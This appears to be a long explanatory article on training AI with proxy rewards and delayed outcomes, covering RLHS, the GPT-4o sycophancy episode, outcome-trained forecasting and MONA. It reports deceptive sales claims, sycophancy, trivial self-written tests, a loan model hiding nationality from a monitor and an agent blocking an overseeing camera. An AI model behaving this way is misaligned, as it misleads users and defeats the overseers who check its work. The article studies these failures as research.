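If the delay L can't be shortened, the controller can pause until results arrive. Suppose it does this after every two units. If there is no noise, it finds at d = 12 that the true reward has started to fall, and goes back to the version from d = 10. The true reward has fallen no lower than 3.05 after the peak, but the process has taken 72 days, 60 of them spent waiting.

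A controller that has overshot badly can return to the best policy it has measured, but only if that version was saved. OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o in this way in 2025. Rollback doesn't undo the effects on people who used the model. Developers can't entirely prevent such effects by testing in private, because some late outcomes appear only when people use the system.

A common safeguard is to subtract a penalty from the reward that grows as the model moves away from its starting point. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty didn't raise the true reward at any given distance from that point, so it worked like stopping training early. They caution that this result may depend on the training settings.

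In theory, fresh feedback does more. Gao and colleagues calculate that if developers split the same distance into k equal rounds and train a new reward model for each, the true reward becomes d(a − b log d + b log k). With the illustrative values and d = 20.3, one round gives 2.0 and two rounds give 6.2. They assume, but did not test, that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. The formula also implies that the true reward grows without limit as rounds are added, which can't be right. If the feedback has to include late outcomes, each round takes at least L, so a long lag limits the number of rounds.

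Another way to keep steps small is to imitate only the attempts that succeeded. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proves that this update is automatically smaller when the choice of action has less effect on success. Suppose a policy chooses equally often between two actions that succeed 20 and 60 per cent of the time. Three quarters of its successes come from the better action, so the new policy chooses it three quarters of the time, and the success rate rises from 40 to 50 per cent. If the actions succeed 49.5 and 50.5 per cent of the time, the policy barely changes, and the success rate rises only from 50 to 50.005 per cent.

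Russo shows that the exact version of this update can't lower the rate of whatever the controller counts as success. If Y is measured late and the controller counts a high S as success instead, Y can still fall.

### Errors that do no harm

Some errors in a proxy reward don't need correcting. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* analyses *policy gradient*, the standard method of adjusting a language model towards higher reward. In the simplest version of its model, training pushes each response up or down at a rate equal to

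probability of the response × (its reward − the current average reward)

Overrating a bad response therefore tends to do little harm if its reward is still below average, because training still makes that response less likely. An error on a very unlikely response also tends to do little harm, because training adjusts each response in proportion to its probability.

An error in the proxy can even speed up learning. Suppose the best response has a true reward of 1 and a probability of 0.001, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 0.2, and all the others have a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.64. Training on the true reward raises the mediocre response's probability at a rate of 0.29 and the best response's at only 0.0016, so the policy settles on the mediocre response and may stay there for a very long time. If the proxy wrongly gives the mediocre response −1, training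 slightly lowers its probability, and the best response becomes more likely from the start. The paper proves that the time this saves can be arbitrarily long if the best response is unlikely enough at the start.

The proof assumes a single prompt, a simplified policy, exact calculation of every push and very small steps. The result about the time saved also assumes that learning about one response doesn't affect the others. In a more realistic test, the researchers trained a small language model to follow two instructions at once. When one instruction was much easier, giving half credit for each could lead the model to learn only the easier one, while all-or-nothing rewards could teach it both. In other cases, half credit worked and all-or-nothing rewards failed.

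Designers still can't ignore errors. To tell that an error is helpful, they have to know which responses are truly mediocre, and they don't know that until the outcome is measured. The guarantee for unlikely responses also weakens during training, because in the paper's formula the starting probability at which an error is certain to be harmless shrinks exponentially with training time. An overrated response that is too rare to matter in a short run can therefore become dominant in a long one.

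### When strong pursuit becomes catastrophic

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider the opposite extreme, an agent that understands its environment perfectly and maximises its proxy reward without limit. They call an objective *consequentialist* if it scores only outcomes, not how the agent achieved them. They argue that a sufficiently capable agent pursuing a fixed consequentialist objective tends to cause a catastrophe.

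They call an outcome catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold between two cases. In the first, an agent acts without any information. For example, a robot with random settings falls over and lies there, which is useless but safe. In the second, a highly capable robot with a random goal rearranges the world to suit that goal, which would probably be far worse.

Their main theorem gives the least information about the designer's true preferences that a proxy must contain to avoid catastrophe. In simplified form,

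bits needed ≥ D/p

where D measures how far the safety threshold lies above the value of pursuing an arbitrary goal, and p is the highest average probability with which a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome. The division by p arises because the agent can rarely achieve any given safe outcome, so the proxy has to identify many alternatives. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 on a scale where an arbitrary goal achieves about 0.001, and p is one in a million. D is then about 4 bits, so the proxy needs at least 4 million. A comparison between two responses provides at most one bit, so the designer needs at least 4 million comparisons.

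The theorem assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning the value of one gives no information about the value of another. This is a strong assumption, since reward models are useful because people tend to value similar responses similarly. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of outcomes with identical values, but the groups still have to be independent. They argue that p could remain tiny even then, because similar outcomes tend to be achievable or unachievable together. The theorem also assumes that the outcomes an agent can achieve are unrelated to what the designer values.

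Current training also departs from the theorem because developers usually stop training early and then deploy a fixed model, which Marklund and colleagues acknowledge is not explicitly maximising anything. They also prove that, under mild conditions, even a proxy with very little information can improve on acting without information if the agent pursues it gently enough, although the proof doesn't show how gently.

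This is consistent with the results on harmless errors, which cover what happens as a policy moves away from its starting point, not what a perfect maximiser would choose. Pursuing a proxy can improve the true outcome while the policy is still close to its starting point, even if fully maximising the proxy would be disastrous.

Marklund and colleagues also suggest updating the objective as the agent acts, because their theorem applies only to objectives fixed in advance. But a controller that relies on late outcomes can't use them to update its objective until the delay L has passed. In one of their examples, a coding agent runs an electricity grid and earns reward for having few outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent reduces the count by loosening the safety limits that trigger them. If the first late outcome is a catastrophic blackout, restoring an earlier version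 of the agent won't undo it.

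## What happens when AI is trained on ratings given before the consequences?

Someone who asks a chatbot which television to buy can rate the answer straight away, but learns whether the advice was good only after the television arrives. A person gives an *immediate rating* of an AI output before knowing its consequences, and a *hindsight rating* after seeing them, whether real or simulated. RLHF mostly uses immediate ratings, so the immediate rating is the proxy S and the eventual benefit to the user is the late outcome Y.

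### How an answer can influence its own rating

A person who rates advice immediately has to predict how it will turn out, and the advice itself influences that prediction. Training can therefore raise the rating either by improving the outcome or by raising the rater's expectations. For example, a shop's chatbot can't improve the televisions it sells, so once it recommends the best one in stock, the main way left to raise its rating is to raise the customer's expectations.

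Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, define two quantities that separate these effects. Let m be the user's state of mind after the conversation, w the state of the world, and V(w, m) the total benefit the user can expect from then on, with later benefits discounted. Then, in simplified form,

foresight value = average of V(w, m) over w drawn from the user's beliefs, which depend on m

hindsight value = average of V(w, m) over w drawn from a world model

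A *world model* predicts what will happen, and here it is a language model. The state of mind m appears in both formulas because it determines what the user does next. In the foresight value, m also determines the user's beliefs about the world, which the chatbot's answer can change. The hindsight value avoids this influence if developers keep the conversation out of the world model's input.

Suppose (with invented numbers) that a customer needs a television with 8K resolution. Buying a set with 8K is worth 1 to the customer, buying one without it is worth −1, and buying nothing is worth 0. The listing for one set doesn't give its resolution, and 30 per cent of such sets have 8K.

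| Chatbot's answer | Customer's belief that the set has 8K | Customer's choice | Foresight value | Hindsight value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The listing doesn't give the resolution | 30% | Buys nothing | 0 | 0 |
| The set has 8K | 90% | Buys the set | 0.8 | −0.4 |

The false claim scores 0.8 higher than the honest answer on foresight value but 0.4 lower on hindsight value. Asking more people to rate the two answers wouldn't help, because the false claim would raise their expectations too.

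Liang and colleagues distinguish this problem from an earlier finding that RLHF can teach a model to deceive raters who can't see everything it does. In the case they study, a rater can read the whole answer and still misjudge its consequences.

### A shop with hidden product facts

Liang and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated online shop. Each customer wants one of ten kinds of product, such as a laptop or a refrigerator, and has a requirement for it. The shop offers three options, each with a price and eight features. The chatbot has a table of all the features, with some entries unspecified. The customer can't see the table and has to ask the chatbot.

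The chatbots were versions of two open models from Meta, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and Llama 3 with 8 billion. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters played the customer. It talked to the chatbots of two shops, decided what to buy, if anything, and then judged which shop had given the better service. Liang and colleagues collected 11,000 of these comparisons for each task, 10,000 for training and 1,000 for validation, and generated another 1,200 examples for testing.

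They calculated the customer's true utility as follows:

- Buying nothing scores 0.
- Buying a product that doesn't meet the requirement scores −1.
- Buying a suitable product scores the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid.

In one scenario, the customer needed 8K resolution, and two televisions had it, at $1,438 and $1,860. Buying the first would score 1, and the second 1,438/1,860, or 0.77. A third television cost $1,010, and its resolution was unspecified. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings told the customer that it had 8K, and the customer bought it.

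As training on immediate ratings continued, satisfaction rose and true utility fell. By the end of Llama 2's training with reinforcement learning, satisfaction averaged the equivalent of 4.9 out of 5, while true utility averaged −0.71. Customers would have done better on average by buying nothing. An unsuitable purchase scores −1 and no other outcome scores below zero, so at least 71 per cent of customers must have bought something unsuitable.

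In the overoptimisation experiments described earlier, true reward rose before it fell. Liang and colleagues instead describe a steady decline in utility, so stopping early would have limited the damage but not produced a gain. They found the same divergence between satisfaction and utility when Llama 3 recommended restaurants and online courses.

### Showing raters what happens next

The remedy they propose is *reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation*, or RLHS. It changes only the way developers collect ratings:

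1. The chatbot answers, and the customer decides what to do.
2. A world model simulates the consequences, such as finding out whether the television has 8K.
3. The rater sees these consequences before judging the service.
4. Developers train the chatbot on these judgements in the usual way.

The rater no longer has to predict the outcome, and nobody has to wait for a delivery. The table shows results for Llama 2 with two training methods. Satisfaction scores range from −1 to 1.

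| Training method | Ratings used | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with a reward model | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Reinforcement learning with a reward model | Hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Direct training on comparisons | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| Direct training on comparisons | Hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

Hindsight ratings made true utility positive with both methods, although 0.18 is still low. Part of the shortfall may be unavoidable, because the best possible score is 0 when none of the three options is suitable.

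The rest may come from the limited information that the simulated customer still received about the consequences in these runs. One customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and the shop had two, at $950 and $770. A chatbot trained on hindsight ratings told the customer that only the $950 one was suitable. The customer bought it, for a score of 770/950, or 0.81, and had no way of learning about the cheaper one. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that partial hindsight may still encourage a model to hide prices. When they gave the customer complete information, satisfaction matched true utility more closely.

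Training on shop conversations also affected Llama 3's answers on other subjects. On one set of question-answering tests of whether it invents facts, its accuracy was 57 per cent before this training, 50 per cent after training on immediate ratings and 58 per cent after training on hindsight ratings. On another group of tests, the corresponding averages were 44, 43 and 50 per cent. Scores were higher after hindsight training on both, but training on immediate ratings clearly lowered them only on the first.

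### Two hundred human shoppers

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online to use the shop. Each person received a requirement, asked a chatbot about the products, decided whether to buy one and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product, which served as the measure of regret. Half the participants used a chatbot trained on immediate ratings, and the rest used one trained on hindsight ratings.

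| Measure | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots' first ratings differed by only 0.05, which is well within what chance would produce with about 100 people in each group. A company that compared the chatbots by immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer the one that served its customers better. The first rating was correlated with true utility among users of the hindsight-trained chatbot, but there was no significant correlation among users of the other.

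The differences in the other three rows are statistically significant by the usual tests, but those tests may overstate the certainty. There were only ten shopping scenarios, and the chatbots' answers were written in advance, so people in the same group and scenario could receive the same answers. The participants also weren't spending their own money, and the lag was a few minutes.

### Can an inaccurate simulator help?

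A simulated consequence is only a proxy for a real one, but Liang and colleagues argue that it is safer than a rater's prediction because the chatbot's answer can't change the simulator's errors. Suppose a suitable purchase is worth 1, an unsuitable one is worth −1, and the simulator gets the result of one purchase in five wrong, at random. A suitable purchase then scores 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6 on average, and an unsuitable one scores −0.6. The difference is smaller than it should be, but the suitable purchase still scores higher, and the chatbot can't reverse that order by making a false claim.

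They tested this by replacing the 70-billion-parameter world model with Llama 2 itself. Its simulations were less accurate, but the chatbot trained with reinforcement learning still reached a true utility of 0.12, compared to 0.18 with the larger simulator and −0.71 with immediate ratings.

This supports the argument for the shop, but the argument overlooks that a chatbot can steer customers towards the simulator's errors even though it can't change them. If the simulator always overrates one brand, a chatbot that recommends that brand will earn better ratings, and training will make it recommend the brand more often. Keeping the conversation out of the world model's input removes one reason to mislead customers, but it doesn't prevent this overoptimisation. The rater also remembers the conversation, so a persuasive answer could still affect how they judge the simulated result.

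The simulation also has to continue for long enough. Liang and colleagues prove that if it covers N steps, the later consequences it leaves out can change the comparison between two policies by at most

γ^(N+1) × R / (1 − γ)

where γ is the discount factor and R is the difference between the highest and lowest possible reward in one step. With γ = 0.9 and R = 1, the limit is 9 when N is 0, 3.1 when N is 10 and 0.05 when N is 50. This covers only what happens after the simulation stops, so a simulator that is wrong from the first step can still mislead the rater by any amount the rewards allow. In the shop, one fact from a table settles whether a product is suitable. The results of advice about leaving a job depend on many people over several years, and Liang and colleagues accept that such cases will need more elaborate simulation.

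The raters were simulated too. As a check, groups of 30 people compared the two shops in each of ten scenarios, and the majority agreed with the 70-billion-parameter model every time. Ten scenarios are too few to show near-perfect agreement, because ten matches in a row would still happen about 6 per cent of the time if the true rate were 75 per cent. Majority votes also hide disagreement between individuals.

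The main experiments used small chatbots, none of which learned from ratings by real people. The results show that immediate ratings can cause this failure and that simulated hindsight can reduce it in a simple setting. The experiments didn't measure how often the failure happens in commercial training.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known commercial case involves *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. In April 2025, OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version was noticeably more sycophantic and also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

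During reinforcement learning, OpenAI combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable responses, and OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

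A change in weights can make training start to favour flattery. Suppose a frank answer scores 1 on the main signal and 0.5 on the thumbs signal, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. The frank answer gets the higher reward as long as the main signal has more than half of the total weight. If the main signal's weight falls below half, the flattering answer gets the higher reward.

OpenAI tested the update before releasing it. The automated evaluations generally looked good, and in A/B tests the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. It went with the favourable results over the testers' impressions and released the update, which it later said was "the wrong call".

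The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and feedback that the model wasn't behaving as it should. It changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI published two explanations. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. In the second, published on 2 May, it said its early assessment was that several changes may have combined to cause the problem, including the thumbs signal, better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and newer data. Neither post reports an experiment that separates the effects of these changes.

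In the second post, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let volunteers try some models early. These changes should help it catch problems sooner, but the post doesn't explain how the company would measure long-term satisfaction.

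The episode is weak evidence about the effects of measuring outcomes late. OpenAI recognised the problem within three days, some testers had sensed it before the release, and a sycophancy test could have caught it without waiting for late outcomes. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings measured the wrong thing, and neither post includes data on what happened to users who followed the model's advice.

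### Approval and its effects on users

Several experiments have since measured both what people think of a flattering chatbot and how it affects them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people talk to GPT-4o for eight rounds about a real conflict from their past. They randomly assigned each person to one of two versions of the model. One was instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and unacceptable.

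Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) report the results in the *Science* version, which has the same title. On 7-point scales, people who talked to the sycophantic AI rated its responses 0.46 points higher and their likelihood of using it again 0.61 points higher. They were also 1.03 points more convinced that they had been right in the conflict and 0.49 points less willing to apologise or make amends. In two further experiments, 1,605 people imagined being the person Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a conflict, and the effects on their judgement were larger. Telling them that the response came from a person instead of an AI did not significantly change those effects.

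Ordinary chatbots can be as sycophantic as the one in the experiment. Across 11 leading models, Cheng and colleagues found that AI endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did.

Participants answered all the questions right after the conversation, so the experiments measured what they intended to do, not what they later did. The experiments also used a chatbot that disapproved of the user as the comparison, with no neutral version, because Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral responses as approval. The difference could therefore come partly from criticism making people more willing to apologise.

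A later experiment suggests that this matters. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one in conversations about conflicts. Among 1,099 people, those who had a single conversation with the sycophantic version didn't blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. The two results don't directly conflict, because blame and willingness to apologise are different measures.

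In their main study, which followed people for longer, Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 people in the United States to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. After these sessions, people with the sycophantic chatbot felt better and more understood than those with the other chatbots, and found the conversations more helpful.

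But they were less satisfied with their real-life social interactions, averaging 5.51 on a 7-point scale, compared with 5.70 for people with the neutral chatbot. The two groups didn't differ significantly in how much time they spent with other people. The difference in satisfaction was small and based on self-reports, and Ibrahim and colleagues had planned the measure as exploratory, so the finding needs to be replicated.

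They think people were comparing the chatbot with their friends and family. In the neutral group, people felt 0.56 points more understood by other people than by the chatbot. In the sycophantic group, the gap was 0.13 points. Statistically, the narrower gap accounts for 41 per cent of the effect on satisfaction. This is weaker evidence than the main comparison, because the experiment randomly assigned people to chatbots but did not randomly assign the size of the gap.

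These results also cast doubt on whether measuring user satisfaction over a longer period would solve the problem. Over the three weeks, people felt increasingly understood by the sycophantic chatbot, and they continued to find it more helpful than other participants found the other chatbots. A developer who collected the same ratings in week three instead of week one would still have preferred the sycophantic version. The developer would have had to ask about the rest of the user's life to find the possible harm.

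Letting users choose may not help either. In another study by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people tried all three styles without labels, and 54.6 per cent wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it were more likely to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging style were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice.

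### Ratings from users who had already acted

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers from Anthropic and elsewhere, examined more than 500,000 interactions that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. An automated classifier looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, moral judgements or actions. In one pattern, the AI wrote complete messages for users to send to romantic partners. Severe cases were rare in ordinary use, and the most common kind occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

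Users gave conversations with moderate or severe potential for such distortion a thumbs-up more often than average. This held for all three kinds. The pattern changed when the conversation contained signs that the distortion had actually happened:

| Signs in the conversation | Share of thumbs-up ratings |
|---|---|
| The user had adopted a false belief | Above average |
| The user had accepted a moral judgement that wasn't their own | Well below average |
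| The user had taken an action that didn't fit their values | Well below average |

Some of the users in the last row had sent a message that the AI wrote and then regretted it. One said, "I should have listened to my own intuition". Their ratings were close to real hindsight ratings. Users who had adopted false beliefs mostly still held them, so they saw nothing to regret. A hindsight rating can reveal a harm only if the rater recognises it. In the simulated shop, the rater learned for certain that the television lacked 8K, but a user who believes in a conspiracy may never be corrected so clearly.

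The method partly explains the low ratings in the last two rows. The classifier often identified these cases by expressions of regret, and people who express regret are more likely to give a thumbs-down. Users also chose whether to leave a rating, and Sharma and colleagues couldn't tell how the same users would have rated a different response.

They also tested a preference model, another name for a reward model, that developers had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses. It sometimes gave a higher score to the response with more potential to distort the user's beliefs or choices, so training for those three qualities didn't reliably remove the problem.

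This still falls short of measuring long-term benefit. Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation separately and couldn't follow users across conversations. If someone gives a thumbs-up and later regrets the advice, the data contain only the thumbs-up unless the person returns to the same conversation and says so.

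## Should an AI system be rewarded by late outcomes or by a forecast of them?

An immediate rating can't reflect anything that happens after the rater gives it. Developers could instead wait for the late outcome Y and reward the model on that, or ask a good judge to forecast Y and reward the model on the forecast. Waiting is simplest when the model's whole task is to predict an event, because developers can then score the prediction against what happened.

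### Rewarding predictions of real events

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, trained a language model to forecast events in politics, economics and business. The action A is a probability p that the event will happen, and Y is 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is the *log score*:

reward = Y × log p + (1 − Y) × log(1 − p)

A forecast of 0.7 earns log 0.7 (−0.36) if the event happens and log 0.3 (−1.20) if it doesn't. The table compares three forecasts of an event whose real probability is 70 per cent.

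| Forecast | Reward if it happens | Reward if it doesn't | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 0.7 | −0.36 | −1.20 | −0.61 |
| 0.9 | −0.11 | −2.30 | −0.76 |

The log score is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that reporting the true probability gives the highest average reward. If the true probability is q and the forecast is p, the slope of the average reward with respect to p is q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is zero only when p equals q.

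The model works through each question four times, and training compares each forecast's reward with the average of the four. If the forecasts are 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 and the event happens, the average reward is −0.59. Training then makes the reasoning behind the two higher forecasts more likely and that behind the two lower ones less likely. If the event doesn't happen, it does the opposite.

Turtel and colleagues generated 5,620 yes-or-no questions from news articles and kept 500 for testing. The training questions date from July 2024 to January 2025, and the test questions from February 2025 onwards. They also tested the model on 293 questions that people wrote for the forecasting website Metaculus. The table gives two measures of error. The *Brier score* is the average of (p − Y)². The calibration error is the typical gap between the forecasts and how often the events happened, so it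 is large for a model that is often 90 per cent sure but right in only 60 per cent of those cases.

| Forecaster | Brier score, Metaculus | Calibration error, Metaculus | Brier score, generated questions | Calibration error, generated questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, 32 billion parameters | 0.247 | 0.218 | 0.243 | 0.173 |
| Original model, seven forecasts combined | 0.239 | 0.229 | 0.248 | 0.186 |
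| Larger model, 235 billion parameters | 0.211 | 0.191 | 0.226 | 0.170 |
| Original model after training | 0.179 | 0.104 | 0.198 | 0.060 |

Training on outcomes cut the Brier score on the Metaculus questions by 27 per cent and more than halved the calibration error. The trained model also did better than a model seven times its size. But the original model was barely better than always answering 50 per cent, which gives a Brier score of 0.25, and on the log score it was slightly worse. Some of the gain may therefore have come from correcting overconfidence rather than from understanding events better. The comparisons don't include human forecasters.

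### Replaying the past or waiting for the future

Turtel and colleagues didn't have to wait for these events, because they had all been settled before training began. They showed the model only articles published before each question's date and used events from after its knowledge cutoff. A separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, looked up what had happened without seeing the forecasts. Random mistakes in this step only add noise, but a systematic one, such as answering "no" whenever news coverage is thin, would teach the model to give low forecasts for obscure events.

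Replay removes the lag but restricts what the model can practise. It can't search the web freely, because today's pages contain the answers. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FutureWorld*, therefore trained three small models on events that hadn't happened yet. Their system repeats the same steps every day:

1. At 20:00, it gives the model 500 questions that should be settled the next day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas will be 84–85°F.
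2. The model searches the web and makes a forecast. The system stores the searches, the reasoning and the forecast.
3. At 20:30 the next day, the system looks up the outcomes and fills in the rewards, which are −(p − Y)².
4. It updates the model using the completed records.

After eight days, Han and colleagues tested all the daily versions on the same 500 questions. Accuracy, Brier scores and calibration had generally improved for all three models, though the gains are shown in charts, without numbers in the text. The models could also read prediction markets, which publish the odds of many such events, so they may have improved partly by learning to look up other people's forecasts. Han and colleagues leave that question to later work.

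### The costs of waiting

Even with a lag of one day, many outcomes aren't available on time. On average over five days, Han and colleagues couldn't retrieve 36 per cent of outcomes at the scheduled hour, because websites were slow to publish them or events had been postponed. They discarded those questions, leaving about 320 of each day's 500. Discarding questions wastes data and can bias what remains. If postponed events rarely enter the training data, the model gets little training in predicting postponements.

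A late reward applies to the behaviour of an older version of the model. In FutureWorld, the model answers each evening's questions half an hour before it trains on the previous evening's, so each record it trains on comes from a version one update old. With daily updates and a 90-day lag, the records would be about 90 updates old, and many of the rewards would be for behaviour the model no longer shows.

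The usual correction weights each old record by the probability that the current model would produce it, divided by the probability that the old model would. This works for short tasks, but over many steps the ratios multiply. A record of 100 steps gets a weight of 132 (1.05¹⁰⁰) if each step has become 5 per cent more likely, and 0.006 if each has become 5 per cent less likely. A few records then dominate the update, which makes it noisy. Capping the weights reduces the noise but leaves the correction incomplete.

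Replay avoids stale rewards in forecasting because the current model can make a new forecast of an old event. This works only because the forecast didn't affect the event. An agent that acts on the world can't learn from old records so easily, because a record of what happened after a company chose one design doesn't show what would have happened if it had chosen another.

Long tasks also make it hard to tell how much each step contributed to the outcome. Suppose a task has 100 steps, and chance variation in each one independently moves the final outcome by about 1 unit. To measure the effect of a choice at one step, someone has to detect it against variation of about 10 units from the other 99. Measuring it to within 0.5 units takes about 1,600 completed tasks, half with that choice and half without.

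Rewarding each step separately makes this easier. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says such *process rewards* help with long reasoning but warns that step labels are expensive and that a model can learn to write steps that only sound right. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes training a model to write critiques. Late in training, the process reward rose unreasonably while the outcome reward fell, because the model had learned to repeat the same critique many times.

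*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes the same danger in web tasks. If a model earns points just for filling in a field, it learns to fill in fields and never finishes the form. The paper recommends rewarding the steps only if the model reaches the real goal.

### Any route to the outcome earns the reward

A model that writes software, trades or manages accounts influences the outcomes used to reward it and can also influence how people measure them, whereas a model that forecasts elections has almost no influence over them. Training on outcomes reinforces whatever behavior raised the recorded result, whether or not anyone understands how.

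*Reward hacking* means getting a high reward in a way the designers wouldn't want if they understood it. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, are most concerned about reward hacks that need several steps, none of which is enough alone. An early step can weaken the checks on a later one, and the *overseer* (the person or system that supplies the reward) may look at each step and find nothing wrong. If the overseer notices the hack, developers can change the reward, but Farquhar and colleagues expect that future systems will find strategies that people can't recognise as bad.

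Their method is *myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval*, or MONA. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours an action according to

reward now + expected later rewards

and MONA replaces the second part:

reward now + overseer's approval

The approval is the overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task, made without seeing what the action led to. During MONA training, developers split each record into separate steps, so a reward at step 5 can't reinforce what the model did at any earlier step. In the potential-based shaping described earlier, by contrast, the late reward still determines which policy is best.

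A model trained this way can still plan ahead, but it learns only the plans whose steps look good to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the model has an incentive to control its present reward and approval, but none to control later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current step.

### Three tests of MONA

In all three tests, Farquhar and colleagues used the same rewards for ordinary training and MONA. The two methods differed only in whether later rewards could reinforce earlier steps.

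In the first, a language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. Another copy of the model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much they covered. The program's score was mainly the share of the model's own tests that it passed.

Passing the tests counted ten times as much as writing them. Suppose thorough and trivial tests both score 0.9 for correctness, but the program passes 60 per cent of the thorough ones and all the trivial ones. Under ordinary training, the thorough tests earn 0.09 + 0.6 = 0.69 and the trivial tests earn 0.09 + 1 = 1.09, so the model is rewarded more for writing trivial tests. Under MONA, both kinds earn 0.09 at the first step, so the model has no reason to make its tests easier.

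After about 500 training steps, the ordinarily trained model was writing the same trivial test ten times. For one problem, which asked for a program to sort a list, every test used an already sorted list, and the program returned the list unchanged. The MONA model's recorded reward was lower, but its programs did better on high-quality tests that neither model had seen.

In the second test, the same language model summarised a fictional loan application, then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. A monitor penalised summaries that mentioned nationality. The test was designed so that the applicant's nationality always predicted the "correct" decision, while whether income exceeded expenses predicted it 70 per cent of the time. A right decision scored 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best possible average without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

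The ordinarily trained model scored above 0.4 while almost never triggering the monitor. It had learned to describe the same facts more harshly for English applicants, who were always rejected in the data, than for Welsh ones. When Farquhar and colleagues changed only the stated nationality, the model's decisions changed. The MONA model scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality made no difference.

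The third test took place on a grid of 16 squares, where an agent earned 1 point for each of two boxes it pushed into a hole. A camera ended the task when it detected a box going in, so the agent was supposed to push in only one. But it could block the camera with a box and then push in both. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives the rates from the original published data for a neural network agent. By the end of ordinary training, the agent blocked the camera 91.5 per cent of the time. With MONA and perfect approval, it never blocked the camera and completed the task properly 99.9 per cent of the time.

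The results support the claim that passing later rewards back causes this kind of failure. However, Farquhar and colleagues built all three settings to contain a reward hack, and two of the settings had only two steps. They also told the programming model that it was a bad programmer, to leave room for improvement. The tests therefore don't show how often multi-step hacks arise in ordinary training.

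### What poor foresight gives up

How well MONA works depends on how well the overseer can forecast. If the approval for each action equals the reward an expert could expect to earn from that point on, the trained model does at least as well as the expert, because at each step it picks the action that would be best if the expert then took over. If the approval equals the expected reward from the best possible continuation, the model learns the best possible policy.

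Real overseers miss good ideas. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that top players first took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. An expert overseer would have given that move little approval. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA would make such moves difficult or impossible to learn, and in early 2025 they didn't recommend MONA for the AI systems of that time.

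To measure the effect of poor foresight in the camera task, the researchers added random errors to the approval. As the errors grew, the agent that looked only one step ahead completed the task properly less often. Letting rewards pass back over a few steps restored much of the performance, and even with large errors, some horizon worked well without hacking. With a longer horizon, the agent blocked the camera.

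Heath replaced the perfect overseer with a learned one, which estimated the probabilities of good behaviour and of hacking and used the difference as the approval. In the best run, the agent never blocked the camera but completed the task properly only 11.9 per cent of the time. This is limited evidence about the learned overseer. The run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, which may explain the poor performance. An agent that usually fails at the task may also not have learned how to cheat.

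### When approval depends on the result

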